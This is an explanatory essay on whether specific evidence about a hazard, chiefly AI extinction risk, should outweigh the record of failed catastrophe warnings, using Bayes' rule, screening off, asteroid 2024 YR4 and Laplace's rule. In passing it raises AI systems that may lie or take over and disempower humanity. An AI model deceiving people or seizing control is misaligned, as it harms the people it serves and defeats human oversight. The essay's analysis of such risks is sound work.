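# When should specific evidence about a hazard outweigh the record of failed catastrophe warnings?

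## What is the argument from failed warnings, and how do its critics answer?

The argument from failed warnings is an inductive argument for doubting predictions of catastrophe. People have often warned that some hazard was about to ruin civilisation, and these warnings almost never came true, so the argument concludes that the latest one probably won't either. This argument is one of the most common replies to the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A *warning* here is a public claim that a named hazard will, or probably will, cause a catastrophe.

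Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, gave a short version of the argument in December 2024, on a panel published as DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). She said she was not worried about extinction because people had at some point thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who moderated the panel, described a version specific to AI, in which companies keep releasing new systems, no catastrophe follows, and the public starts to discount the people who warned of one.

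Guo's examples are poor. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay largely unsympathetic to prophets of doom, reports no popular fear of technological apocalypse in the decades when trains and electric light spread. The nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end. According to the essay, the first such fear to spread widely among the public came after the First World War and concerned modern weaponry. Victorians did fear trains, but mostly because they thought passengers could be injured or suffer nervous harm. When a fear that limited proves unfounded, it tells us little about fears of extinction.

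Another version of the argument compares AI to coffee. Rulers once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, but coffee turned out to be harmless, and the argument is that AI will too. According to *The Doomers Were Right*, a blog essay on the same dispute, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has likened fears of AI to fears of coffee. The essay also names the writer Daniel Jeffries as a defender of this kind of argument and the blogger Scott Alexander as a critic.

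Published versions of the argument usually list more failed warnings. The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, cites four predictions, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against humanity surviving the century and Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. He concludes that readers should take AI fears with "a grain of salt". The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, starts his list after the First World War and continues through nuclear war to terrorism. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the AI apocalypse is no different from its predecessors, so the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers and more from students of old anxieties.

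Mueller also objects to how people now phrase their fears, because someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years can claim to have been 90 per cent right if nothing happens. He has a point, but it also counts against his own list. A 10 per cent forecast does not fail when the event doesn't happen, and it is not a warning in the sense defined above, since its author thinks the catastrophe improbable. One can check such forecasts only as a group, by seeing whether about a tenth of them come true.

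### One failure and many

Alexander objects to the logic of the coffee comparison. A single case in which people worried and nothing happened shows only that such cases exist, which everybody knew. He likens it to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. How the speaker found the example also matters. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing it, though a case drawn at random from all past scares would be slight evidence.

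Alexander notices the same habit in himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed that story as a lesson in humility, but on reflection he could not say why it was better than the one about coffee. An expert once being wrong to call something impossible is little evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

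The argument has a much better version, though, and it does not rest on any one case:

1. Warnings of civilisation-wide catastrophe have nearly always failed.
2. The warning about AI is a warning of that kind.
3. Before looking at the details of a new case, one should give it roughly the probability that the record of its kind suggests.
4. So the warning about AI starts with a low probability.

The word "starts" matters because these steps only put the burden of proof on the person who issues the warning. They don't show that the warning is false or that it is pointless to look further.

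Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a related case in *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 blog post. He writes that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented on some measure. Opponents often blocked one for a time, at least in some large region, and on average those regions did badly as a result. Hanson accepts that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but before resisting a particular one he wants "concrete reasons" to expect it to be unusually bad compared with that record. The features people cite about AI (it will be smarter, it may lie, it will move faster, it will cost jobs) do not persuade him that it is an exception. His record differs from Bailey's because it covers what happened to places that refused a change, not what share of warnings came true.

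Critics of the argument reply that the warning about AI is backed by *mechanism-specific evidence*, meaning causal arguments, measurements and experiments about how this particular hazard would do its harm. They say that anyone who has such evidence should judge the warning by it and give little or no weight to the failure of earlier warnings about other things. Defenders respond that the failed warnings also had specific arguments, which people at the time found convincing. Without knowing how convincing those arguments seemed, we can't tell how much weight a convincing argument about AI deserves.

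*Memetic Judo #1*, a guide for people who debate AI risk, replies that the induction from failed warnings is valid but weak. It is a rule of thumb for people who know nothing else, and they still have a duty to examine the evidence. Even the Palladium essay, whose theme is the long run of false apocalypses, grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated apart from the trend. Hanson observes in rebuttal that most doomers of the past could also justify their fears with scenarios in which huge losses seemed possible. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further, in a post that Alexander quotes and attacks in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen argues that destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to picture how the parts of a changed world would fit together, so people become gloomier the longer they argue about the future. If he is right, long and detailed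 arguments for doom will appear whether or not doom is coming.

### The arithmetic of a warning

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence. It often comes from a *base rate*, the share of cases in a *reference class* in which the event occurred. The reference class is the set of past cases grouped with the new one. A *track-record prior* is the probability someone gives a new warning based on how earlier warnings turned out, before examining the new warning's own evidence. Taking the *outside view* means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, while taking the *inside view* means judging it by its own details. In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Hanson's position, one participant suggests dropping both labels, and another then restates the question as how much to trust causal models relative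 to extrapolated trends.

Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2 per cent, for instance, is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *posterior* odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, it is P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

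Suppose the fire alarm in a block of flats has gone off fifty times, once because of a fire. The base rate is 1 in 50, which gives prior odds of 1 to 49. The alarm goes off again, and a resident opens her door and smells smoke. If nine in ten real fires would have put a smell of smoke on the stairs by now, and one in ten false alarms would too, because somebody has burnt their dinner, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The posterior odds are then 9 to 49, and the probability of a fire has risen from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. A fire is still unlikely, but she should go downstairs, because the walk takes only a few minutes and a fire could kill her.

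If burnt dinners were instead the usual cause of false alarms in this building, so that half of those alarms came with a smell of smoke, the ratio would drop to 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the probability of a fire to about 3.5 per cent. The smoke on the stairs would be as thick as before, and only the chance of her smelling it without a fire would have changed.

The two sides disagree about this second number, the probability of the evidence if there is no fire. Critics of the argument from failed warnings point to the smoke. Their opponents answer that nobody recorded whether the earlier false alarms also came with a smell of smoke. In these terms, Cowen's view is that arguing about the future produces smoke even when there is no fire, which would push the ratio down towards 1, where the evidence doesn't change the probability of a fire.

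The prior remains part of the calculation however large the likelihood ratio gets. Strong evidence can *outweigh* a low prior, but whether it can ever *screen off* the record is a separate question. If it did, someone who had the evidence would learn nothing more about the hazard from the record.

### Choosing the class and counting the cases

Bayes' rule does not specify which reference class to use, and Alexander shows how much the base rate depends on that choice. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since the beginning of agriculture and none has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0 per cent. More intelligent species have also succeeded older ones a dozen or so times, from *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis* and onwards, and in his telling the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. The second count is loose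 prehistory, which he offers to make a point about method. LessWrong users call arguing over the choice "reference class tennis". Anyone who prefers one class has to argue that AI resembles its members more closely, which is itself an argument about AI.

A defender of the record can fairly object that both of Alexander's classes consist of hazards, whereas the argument from failed warnings needs a class of *warnings*, because it concerns the reliability of the people who issue them. But a class of warnings has the same problem. *Memetic Judo #1* includes a tally by a contributor, Will Petillo, who says he worked from memory. He sets aside religious prophecy and keeps only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported, which leaves four. He scores Malthusian famine as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real or probably real threats that people wholly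 or mostly averted by acting. His list still shows how unsettled the record is, since Bailey and Mueller both count nuclear war as a failed prophecy and Petillo counts it as a true one.

*The Doomers Were Right* also contests the record, pointing out that machines did put textile workers out of work and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, as people had warned. These cases help the critics less than the title suggests. The people who issued the warnings often saw the mechanism correctly but badly overestimated the damage, and the dispute about AI is over how large the damage will be.

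People cite old scares to suggest that fears usually prove empty. Alexander objects that this follows only if false alarms have been more common than dangers that people ignored. He can name many ignored dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He knows of nobody who has counted both, and he suspects that doing so may be impossible in principle. He also concedes that banning examples without a count would rule out most public debate, including his own side's arguments.

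His demand is slightly too broad, because a danger that nobody warned about is evidence that people worry too little, not evidence about how reliable warnings are. The track-record prior depends on the share of warnings that came true, so leaded petrol belongs in the count only if somebody raised the alarm and others ignored it. The sceptics' lists can't be used to estimate that share. Bailey chose his four cases because they had failed, and a list chosen that way would look the same whether one warning in five comes true or one in five thousand.

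The lack of any successful prediction of human extinction is weaker evidence against the danger than it seems. A sceptic may say that nobody needs to count successful predictions of the end of civilisation, because civilisation still exists and the number is plainly zero. But as *Memetic Judo #1* notes, a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and nobody would be left to record it, so every generation able to check the record finds no successes, however great the danger was. The zero is more informative about collapses that would have left survivors, since they could have recorded them. Alexander lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS among catastrophes that somebody had foretold, so the number is no longer zero once the class includes mass death.

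The rebuttal also has a gap, which may be harder to fill. Using it requires finding out how convincing the failed warnings seemed to careful readers who did not yet know the outcome. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, met the same difficulty in a review of the history of AI forecasting, where the failed predictions were hopeful ones. Its reviewer considered whether the critics of early AI optimism would have persuaded him at the time. He guessed that the most substantive of them, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have, but said he could not be confident.

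## When does specific evidence make the record irrelevant, and when does it only outweigh it?

When specific evidence only outweighs a low prior, the record of failed warnings still affects the estimate, so two people who interpret the record differently will still disagree after seeing the evidence. Evidence that makes the record irrelevant removes that disagreement, even if the evidence is weak.

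### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced screening off in *The Direction of Time*, as part of an account of when two correlated events have a common cause. Brian Weatherson, in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a draft paper on the theory of knowledge, restates the definition as two conditions. Let H be the claim that a warning is true, E the specific evidence for it and R the record of failed warnings. Then E screens off R from H if:

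1. P(H | R) ≠ P(H), so that the record alone is evidence about the warning;
2. P(H | E and R) = P(H | E), so that someone who has the evidence learns nothing more about the warning from the record.

Reichenbach's first condition requires R to raise the probability of H. A record of failures lowers it, but the idea is the same.

Weatherson illustrates the definition with a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that she was at the scene. If he already knows she was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints add nothing, although he still doesn't know whether she did it. In another of his examples, a voter comes from either Alabama or Massachusetts, and the state is good evidence about whether the voter chose Barack Obama. But according to the polls Weatherson cites, pro-choice voters in both states backed Obama at about the same rate, a little under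 two to one. Someone who learns that the voter is pro-choice can therefore ignore the state, but she will still be wrong more than a third of the time if she guesses Obama.

Strong evidence can also fail to screen off the record. Suppose two people agree that the evidence about a hazard has a likelihood ratio of 100, but one thinks the record of past warnings justifies a prior of 1 in 10 and the other thinks it justifies 1 in 1,000. Their posterior probabilities are about 92 per cent and 9 per cent. If the likelihood ratio were 10,000, they would reach 99.9 per cent and 91 per cent, so both would call the warning probably true, and the evidence would have outweighed the low prior. But the more sceptical of the two would still think a false alarm about a hundred times more likely than the other does, entirely because of the different priors they drew from the record.

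### Arguments and authorities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, applied screening off to expert opinion in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines that Arthur hears claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, says something surprising about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90 per cent likely. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, says something equally surprising about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10 per cent. David backs a claim about physics with a detailed argument and references, and Arthur gives it 90 per cent. Ernie's argument for his claim is full of unsupported steps, and Arthur gives it 10 per cent. David and Ernie both say they have given the best explanation they can.

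At this stage authority and argument seem equally valuable. Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, with references that check out. He also asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which are roughly the same. Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles, but David is still far ahead of Ernie. The speaker's authority adds little once someone has fully understood the argument, but the argument is still worth hearing when only the authority is known.

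Yudkowsky explains the difference with a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time and the pavement is slippery for about nine of them, so if the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery with probability 90 per cent. The sprinkler is on for 10 per cent of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9 per cent. Someone who knows both facts should say 90 per cent, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler:

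Night → Sprinkler → Slippery

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, because the likelihood ratio changes too. Suppose the sprinkler is on for only 1 per cent of the daytime. The prior for a slippery pavement is then 0.9 per cent by day and 9 per cent by night. The likelihood ratio of a running sprinkler is 991 by day and 91 by night, because when the pavement isn't slippery, the sprinkler is less likely to be running by day than by night. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives 9 to 1 in both cases. When E screens off R, an opposite change in the likelihood ratio exactly cancels any change that R makes to the prior odds. Nothing cancelled in the earlier example, because the two people agreed on a likelihood ratio of 100 whatever the record was.

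For expert opinion, Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain:

Truth → Quality of the argument → Expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. If Arthur knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief gives him no further evidence about whether the claim is true, so P(truth | argument and expert) = P(truth | argument).

Yudkowsky then admits that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered won't reveal what he missed. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take thirty years of experience to acquire. Yudkowsky would give a statement about probability slightly more credence if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a leading Bayesian physicist, than if he made it himself. He thinks better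 arguments easily overcome this advantage, and notes that he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

His chain also assumes that Arthur can see how good the argument is. The essay acknowledges this by saying that without enough technical knowledge, the arguments would be "just impressive noises" to him. But Arthur has only his own impression of the argument, which may be mistaken. Even after conditioning on that impression, the expert's belief is still evidence about the truth, because the expert may have noticed a flaw that Arthur missed.

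The record of failed warnings also differs from the expert's belief in how it relates to the argument. Barry believes his claim because of the argument for it, but arguments about AI did not cause the failed famine forecasts of the 1970s. Those forecasts can bear on a new warning only through something the old and new cases share.

### Three things the record can tell us

Past and present warnings have at least three things in common that a record of failures could inform us about:

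- (a) how good the arguments for such warnings usually are;
- (b) how often the world absorbs or averts such hazards;
- (c) how well readers judge such arguments.

Examining an argument directly can make the usual quality of such arguments irrelevant. If most famine forecasts have rested on a false premise about crop yields, a reader should start by suspecting the next one of the same fault. If she then establishes that its premise about yields is true, the usual quality of famine forecasts no longer matters, just as Charles's arrest record stops mattering once his references check out. Critics of the argument from failed warnings are right about this much, provided the reader really has established that the premise is true.

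A correct argument that a hazard exists may not show how well the world will cope with it. Will Petillo's tally of expert-backed warnings scores the ozone hole as a real threat that people averted. If he is right, the chemistry behind the warning was sound, and catastrophe didn't follow because people responded. Suppose an argument makes it 90 per cent likely that a hazard is real, and the world absorbs or averts nine real hazards in ten. The probability of catastrophe is then 9 per cent. If the world copes with only half of them, it is 45 per cent. The argument for the hazard cannot settle which figure is right, so the record still matters. The argument can replace the record here only if it also models the response, for example by showing how much time people would have, what they could do and why it would fail.

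The record of how well people judge arguments for catastrophe is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning or sources are. Examining an argument does not make this record irrelevant, because the reader examines the argument with the same judgement that is in doubt. If careful readers have often found bad arguments for catastrophe convincing, she can't dismiss that fact by saying that she has read this argument carefully and finds it convincing, because they could have said the same about theirs.

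### An asteroid that missed

Asteroid warnings show how far specific evidence can make a record irrelevant. On 27 December 2024, the ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), its probability of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New data cut the probability to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.28 per cent the day after. On 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network ended its alert with a *Final Notification* (2025) that put the probability at 0.004 per cent.

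There was still a small chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same date, and that chance had risen to 4.3 per cent before the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February 2026. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact, explaining that its knowledge of the asteroid's path had improved but the path itself had not changed. A list of false alarms could therefore include 2024 YR4 twice, once for the Earth and once for the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in one coordinate of the 2032 encounter fell from 23,000 to 720 kilometres. The new orbit also rules out any impact with the Earth over the next hundred years.

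Monitoring systems calculate these probabilities from observations of the asteroid's position, which all have some error. *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (Vereš, Farnocchia and colleagues, 2014) describes how the main systems generate many "virtual asteroids" on orbits that fit the observations, follow each one forward under gravity and look for those that hit the Earth. The impact probability is roughly the weighted share of possible orbits that end in a collision.

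Such a probability often rises before it falls to zero. Suppose the possible positions of an asteroid on the day of the encounter form a line 500,000 kilometres long, all equally likely, and the Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of it. The impact probability is about 2.5 per cent. Another night's observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. There is about an 80 per cent chance that the Earth is still on the line, which raises the probability to 3.2 per cent, and about a 20 per cent chance that it isn't, which reduces the probability to zero. The average of the two outcomes is still 2.5 per cent, as it must be for a calibrated forecast, but a small rise is more likely than a fall to zero. Among many asteroids like this one, about 80 per cent would show at least one rise, and nearly all of those would later fall to zero. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant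 impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood, and 2024 YR4 followed it. The agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent on the same day as NASA's.

We should therefore expect a run of withdrawn alerts if the calculations are right. Before 2024 YR4, the best-known alert was for Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres wide that in December 2004 had a calculated chance of about 1 in 38 of hitting the Earth in 2029. Further observations ruled out that impact. Suppose a sceptic suspects that the true chance of impact is zero for every alert. On that theory, both asteroids were certain to miss. If the published probabilities were right, the chance that both would miss was 37/38 × 0.969, or about 94 per cent. The two false alarms therefore favour the sceptic's theory over the published probabilities by a factor of only 1.06.

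Alerts about less likely impacts add even less to the record. *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024), which describes ESA's software, reports that 1,500 asteroids were on the agency's risk list in April 2024. Only a few, all small, had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on the search for older images of that asteroid, mentions the more recent 2025 FA22, whose chance of impact reached 1 in 8,300 before observers ruled it out, the expected outcome at those odds.

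If astronomers had instead announced a 60 per cent chance of impact each time, five misses in a row would have had a probability of about 1 per cent (0.4⁵), and there would be good reason to distrust the sixth announcement. Failed warnings therefore count against the methods that produced them. The alert for 2024 YR4 was not a warning in the sense defined earlier, because even when the estimated chance of impact was highest, astronomers thought the asteroid would almost certainly miss.

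Hits and simulations are better evidence than misses that the published probabilities are right. Misses alone can't show this, because a system that issued tiny probabilities at random would also record them. In October 2008 the monitoring systems gave 2008 TC3, a rock between 2 and 4 metres wide, an impact probability of about 100 per cent, and it struck the Earth about 20 hours after its discovery. *Monitoring near-Earth-object discoveries for imminent impactors* (2018) describes a newer system, Neoranger, that correctly predicts this impact and that of 2014 AA from the original observations and rarely gives false alarms. Vereš and colleagues simulated a year of observations of 133 asteroids that would hit the Earth and 8,275 that would pass close by. The survey quickly ruled out an impact for most of the near misses, but some still had an impact probability above one in a million on the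 day of closest approach. The method therefore normally produces some alerts for harmless asteroids even when it works. The real hits were of very small objects, but the same laws of motion apply to larger ones.

### The case for trusting the record anyway

The astronomer Germano D'Abramo has argued that the record should replace the orbit calculation. He first made the case in *A posteriori reading of Virtual Impactors impact probability*, where he compares frequent alerts to "crying wolf", bad faith apart. D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, defines a probability W for asteroids of a given size:

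W = (impacts per year) / (new alerts per year)

W, the base rate of impacts among alerts, is less than one in a million for an asteroid the size of Apophis. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 1 in 38 that the monitoring systems announced. D'Abramo concludes that W is the proper impact probability of a newly discovered asteroid. He also objects that the monitoring systems' figure changes with every new batch of observations, so it is unclear which value to use.

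D'Abramo's W is the correct probability of impact for someone "only knowing" that an alert exists, but anybody who has also seen the orbit calculation knows more than that. W averages over all alerts, most of which carry tiny probabilities, so it is the same for two asteroids of equal size even if one has a 1 in a million chance of impact and the other is certain to hit. D'Abramo offers 2008 TC3 as a success for W, which is close to 1 for objects that small. But W would also have been close to 1 for a rock of the same size on the risk list that was going to miss. The impact probability calculated from the orbit changes as observations come in, and the latest figure is the one to use because it takes in the most observations.

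His ratio is more useful as a check on the whole system. If the published probabilities are calibrated, they should add up to the number of impacts over a long enough period. If alerts gave an average probability of 1 in 100 but only one in a million came true, the system would be badly wrong, and W would reveal it. The record can therefore discredit the method, but if the method passes, the record adds no information about a particular asteroid.

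Orbit calculations use a prior over possible orbits, but they don't use the number of earlier alerts that ended in nothing. Neoranger's developers found that a single short set of observations gave even real impactors a negligible impact probability, and they suggest that a different prior might raise it. The choice of prior matters less with more observations.

The record of human error is still relevant. In 1998, in one of the first well-publicised asteroid scares, Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center predicted that asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028. D'Abramo notes that Marsden's first calculations were wrong even on the information he had at the time. Anyone who knew only that a respected astronomer had done the calculations would have had reason to ask how often such calculations contain mistakes. Astronomers now guard against these mistakes by duplicating the work. ESA's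 risk list is independent of NASA's and of a third list that began at the University of Pisa, so an error in one should show up as a disagreement with the others.

An orbit calculation also doesn't predict whether people would deflect the asteroid. Without the Webb observations, astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again, which would have been too late to prepare a mission to redirect it, according to *2024 YR4*. A forecast of actual damage would have to account for that timing, and the record of attempts to deflect asteroids would be relevant to that forecast. In September 2022, for instance, NASA's DART spacecraft struck the asteroid moonlet Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit.

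The asteroid case therefore supports the critics of the argument from failed warnings, but it sets a high standard. The orbit calculation makes the record of withdrawn alerts almost irrelevant because astronomers know the laws of motion, can measure their own errors and have tested the method on asteroids that did hit. Someone who claims the same for an argument about another hazard has to show that it has comparable support, since even a long and detailed argument may have none.

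### Does a judgement replace its evidence?

One way to find out whether to trust a method is to test it against known outcomes. A reader of an untested argument has only the evidence and the fact that she found it persuasive. Weatherson asks how these two are related. If a rational person judges from some evidence that a claim is true, her judgement seems to support the claim, since other people who respected her would take it as support. But if she counts both the evidence and her judgement, she seems to count the same thing twice. Either one of the two screens off the other, so that the other adds no further support, or both count separately after all.

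If evidence screens off judgements, a reader who has correctly assessed the evidence about AI learns nothing more from the fact that it persuaded her. The record of how often such readers have been wrong is then irrelevant, because it bears only on how much weight her being persuaded deserves. If judgements screen off evidence, she is left with only the fact that a reader like her was persuaded. The weight of that fact depends entirely on how often such readers have been right, so the record matters even if her reasoning was flawless. Anyone who claims that specific evidence can never free a reader from relying on the record of past readers has to assume something close to this second view.

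Weatherson argues that the second view is false because it leads to a regress. If the reader's judgement replaces her evidence, she must then make a second judgement about what her having made the first one shows. By the same rule, the second judgement replaces the first, a third replaces the second, and so on, until she has no evidence left.

A defender could reply that a rational person makes only judgements she would still endorse after learning that she had made them. Weatherson answers with the example of a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident. When his confidence in a result is x, it should be x + sin(2πx)/50, so when he is 80 per cent sure, he should be about 78 per cent sure. The formula leaves only 0, 50 and 100 per cent unchanged. If the defender were right, the fan could not rationally think that a strong home team will probably, but not certainly, win.

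The best examples on the other side come from the philosopher David Christensen. In one, a medical resident prescribes a treatment, then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He lowers his confidence and rechecks his reasoning. Weatherson agrees that he should recheck, but thinks this may be because a doctor's duty of care demands more than a correct belief. To test this explanation, Weatherson imagines Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift, when doctors are typically too cautious. The symptoms suggest a drug that will probably help but might do harm, and she would normally order more tests before prescribing it. If evidence about her own judgement took precedence, she should correct for excessive caution and skip the tests. Weatherson says that would be a horrible breach of good practice.

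Helen's case shows that evidence about one's own reliability doesn't always decide what to do. It helps less with warnings of catastrophe, where people disagree about which course is cautious. Someone who fears AI would call slowing its development cautious, while Robin Hanson points to regions that did badly after blocking earlier changes.

The regress also refutes only the claim that a judgement completely replaces its evidence. A reader can keep the evidence and still consider how often people like her misjudge such things. Weatherson's own position allows this. He holds that people may rely on the most basic inferences, such as those of elementary logic, without first having reason to think them reliable, but that they need such a reason for other methods. In his example, I shouldn't believe the weight a kitchen scale shows if I don't know whether the scale works. Assessing a long argument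 that a new technology will destroy civilisation is much more like using the scale than like using elementary logic. If readers have often accepted bad arguments of this kind, they have a reason to doubt their assessment of this one, and going over the same argument again won't remove that reason.

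## How strong must the specific evidence be?

Specific evidence must outweigh the record unless it makes the record irrelevant, and how strong the evidence must be depends on how low a prior the record justifies. Suppose people have issued 50 warnings of civilisation-wide catastrophe and none has come true. The observed base rate is zero, but a prior of zero would be absurd, because no evidence could raise it. The usual way to get a better number is the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

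Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain it for forecasters. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the probability that it will occur in the next trial is

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

After 50 warnings and no catastrophe, the prior probability that a new warning is correct is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent, which gives odds of 1 to 51. To raise that probability to 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 51/9, or about 5.7. Reaching 50 per cent requires a ratio of 51, and reaching 90 per cent requires 459.

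The rule assumes that every warning has the same unknown probability p of coming true, and that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. It also treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before anyone sees an outcome. The probability of fifty failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is tiny unless p is small, and the average of p weighted by that probability is 1/52. Laplace meant the rule for someone who knew nothing else about the sun. He added that a sunrise was far more probable for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

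The assumption about p implies that the first warning had a 50 per cent chance of coming true. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, objects that this is far too high for most unprecedented events. The same rule would have given the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, an even chance of collapsing in its first year. The post suggests using 1/(N + M + 2) instead, where N is the number of trials without the event and the forecaster picks M to make the first trial's probability sensible. Someone who would have given the first warning a 1 in 20 chance would set M to 18, which gives 1/70 after 50 failures. An even chance is less unreasonable for a warning than for a building, because the person who issues a warning thinks the catastrophe is probable. After 50 failures, it makes fairly little difference which of these two starting probabilities the forecaster chose.

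What counts as one trial matters more. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a seismologist and her assistant in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21. Warnings raise the same problem. If the 50 warnings were really ten scares, each repeated by five people who had read one another, there were only ten trials and the prior is 1/12. Counting every newspaper article as a warning can make the prior arbitrarily low.

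Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by using time instead of trials. After T years without an event, their formula gives a probability of t/(T + t) that one will occur in the next t years. If we count from the end of the First World War, the chance of a first civilisation-wide catastrophe in the next ten years would be 10/118, or about 8 per cent. But this estimates how often catastrophes happen, whether or not anybody warned of them. They acknowledge that the formula also does badly where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

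### Changing the class

The prior also depends on which warnings go into the record and how one scores them. This table uses invented counts to show how large the effects can be.

| Record | Prior | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 warnings, none fulfilled | 1/52 (1.9%) | 5.7 | 51 |
| Only the 10 that stated a mechanism, none fulfilled | 1/12 (8.3%) | 1.2 | 11 |
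| 100 warnings, including lesser disasters, 5 fulfilled | 6/102 (5.9%) | 1.8 | 16 |
| 50 warnings, 5 of them about real hazards that people averted | 6/52 (11.5%) | already above | 7.7 |
| The original 50, plus 5 fulfilled warnings that the list had left out | 6/57 (10.5%) | already above | 8.5 |

Narrowing the class to warnings with a stated mechanism quadruples the prior, although it adds no warnings that came true. The prior rises only because ten failures pull the estimate down from Laplace's starting point of one half less than fifty do. Someone who starts from 1 in 20 would get 1 in 30 from the narrower class. Once the class contains only warnings with a mechanism, the fact that the AI warning has one can't count in its favour again. Only evidence that its mechanism is more credible than those of the other ten warnings can.

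Widening the class to include disasters short of extinction brings in some successes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, and finds 11 of them. Those events belong in a record of warnings only if somebody predicted them. The wider class's 5.9 per cent is also the probability of a disaster of at least the lesser size. To get the probability of extinction, we would have to multiply it by the share of such disasters that would go on to kill everyone, which we can't work out from history.

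Other authors use classes of hazards instead of warnings. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of each new technology as a ball drawn blindly from an urn, where a black ball means extinction. Using Scott Alexander's rough count of a hundred major inventions, the next ball would have a 1/102 chance of being black. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence, while granting that such a system would be unprecedented. The prior probability that it causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines those classes.

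*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the usual reference classes, such as animal extinctions, past economic transformations or accidents with mass deaths, fits AI existential risk. A class of past warnings partly avoids this objection because it measures human judgement, and people can misjudge an unprecedented hazard in the same way they misjudged earlier ones.

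Whether to correct the prior for averted disasters depends on what it is meant to estimate. If five of the 50 warnings were about hazards that would have caused a catastrophe had everyone ignored them, the chance that a new warning is about such a hazard is 11.5 per cent. The chance that a catastrophe will follow is still 1/52, because people averted all five. This lower figure assumes that people will respond to the new warning as well as they did to the old ones, so it is no argument against responding.

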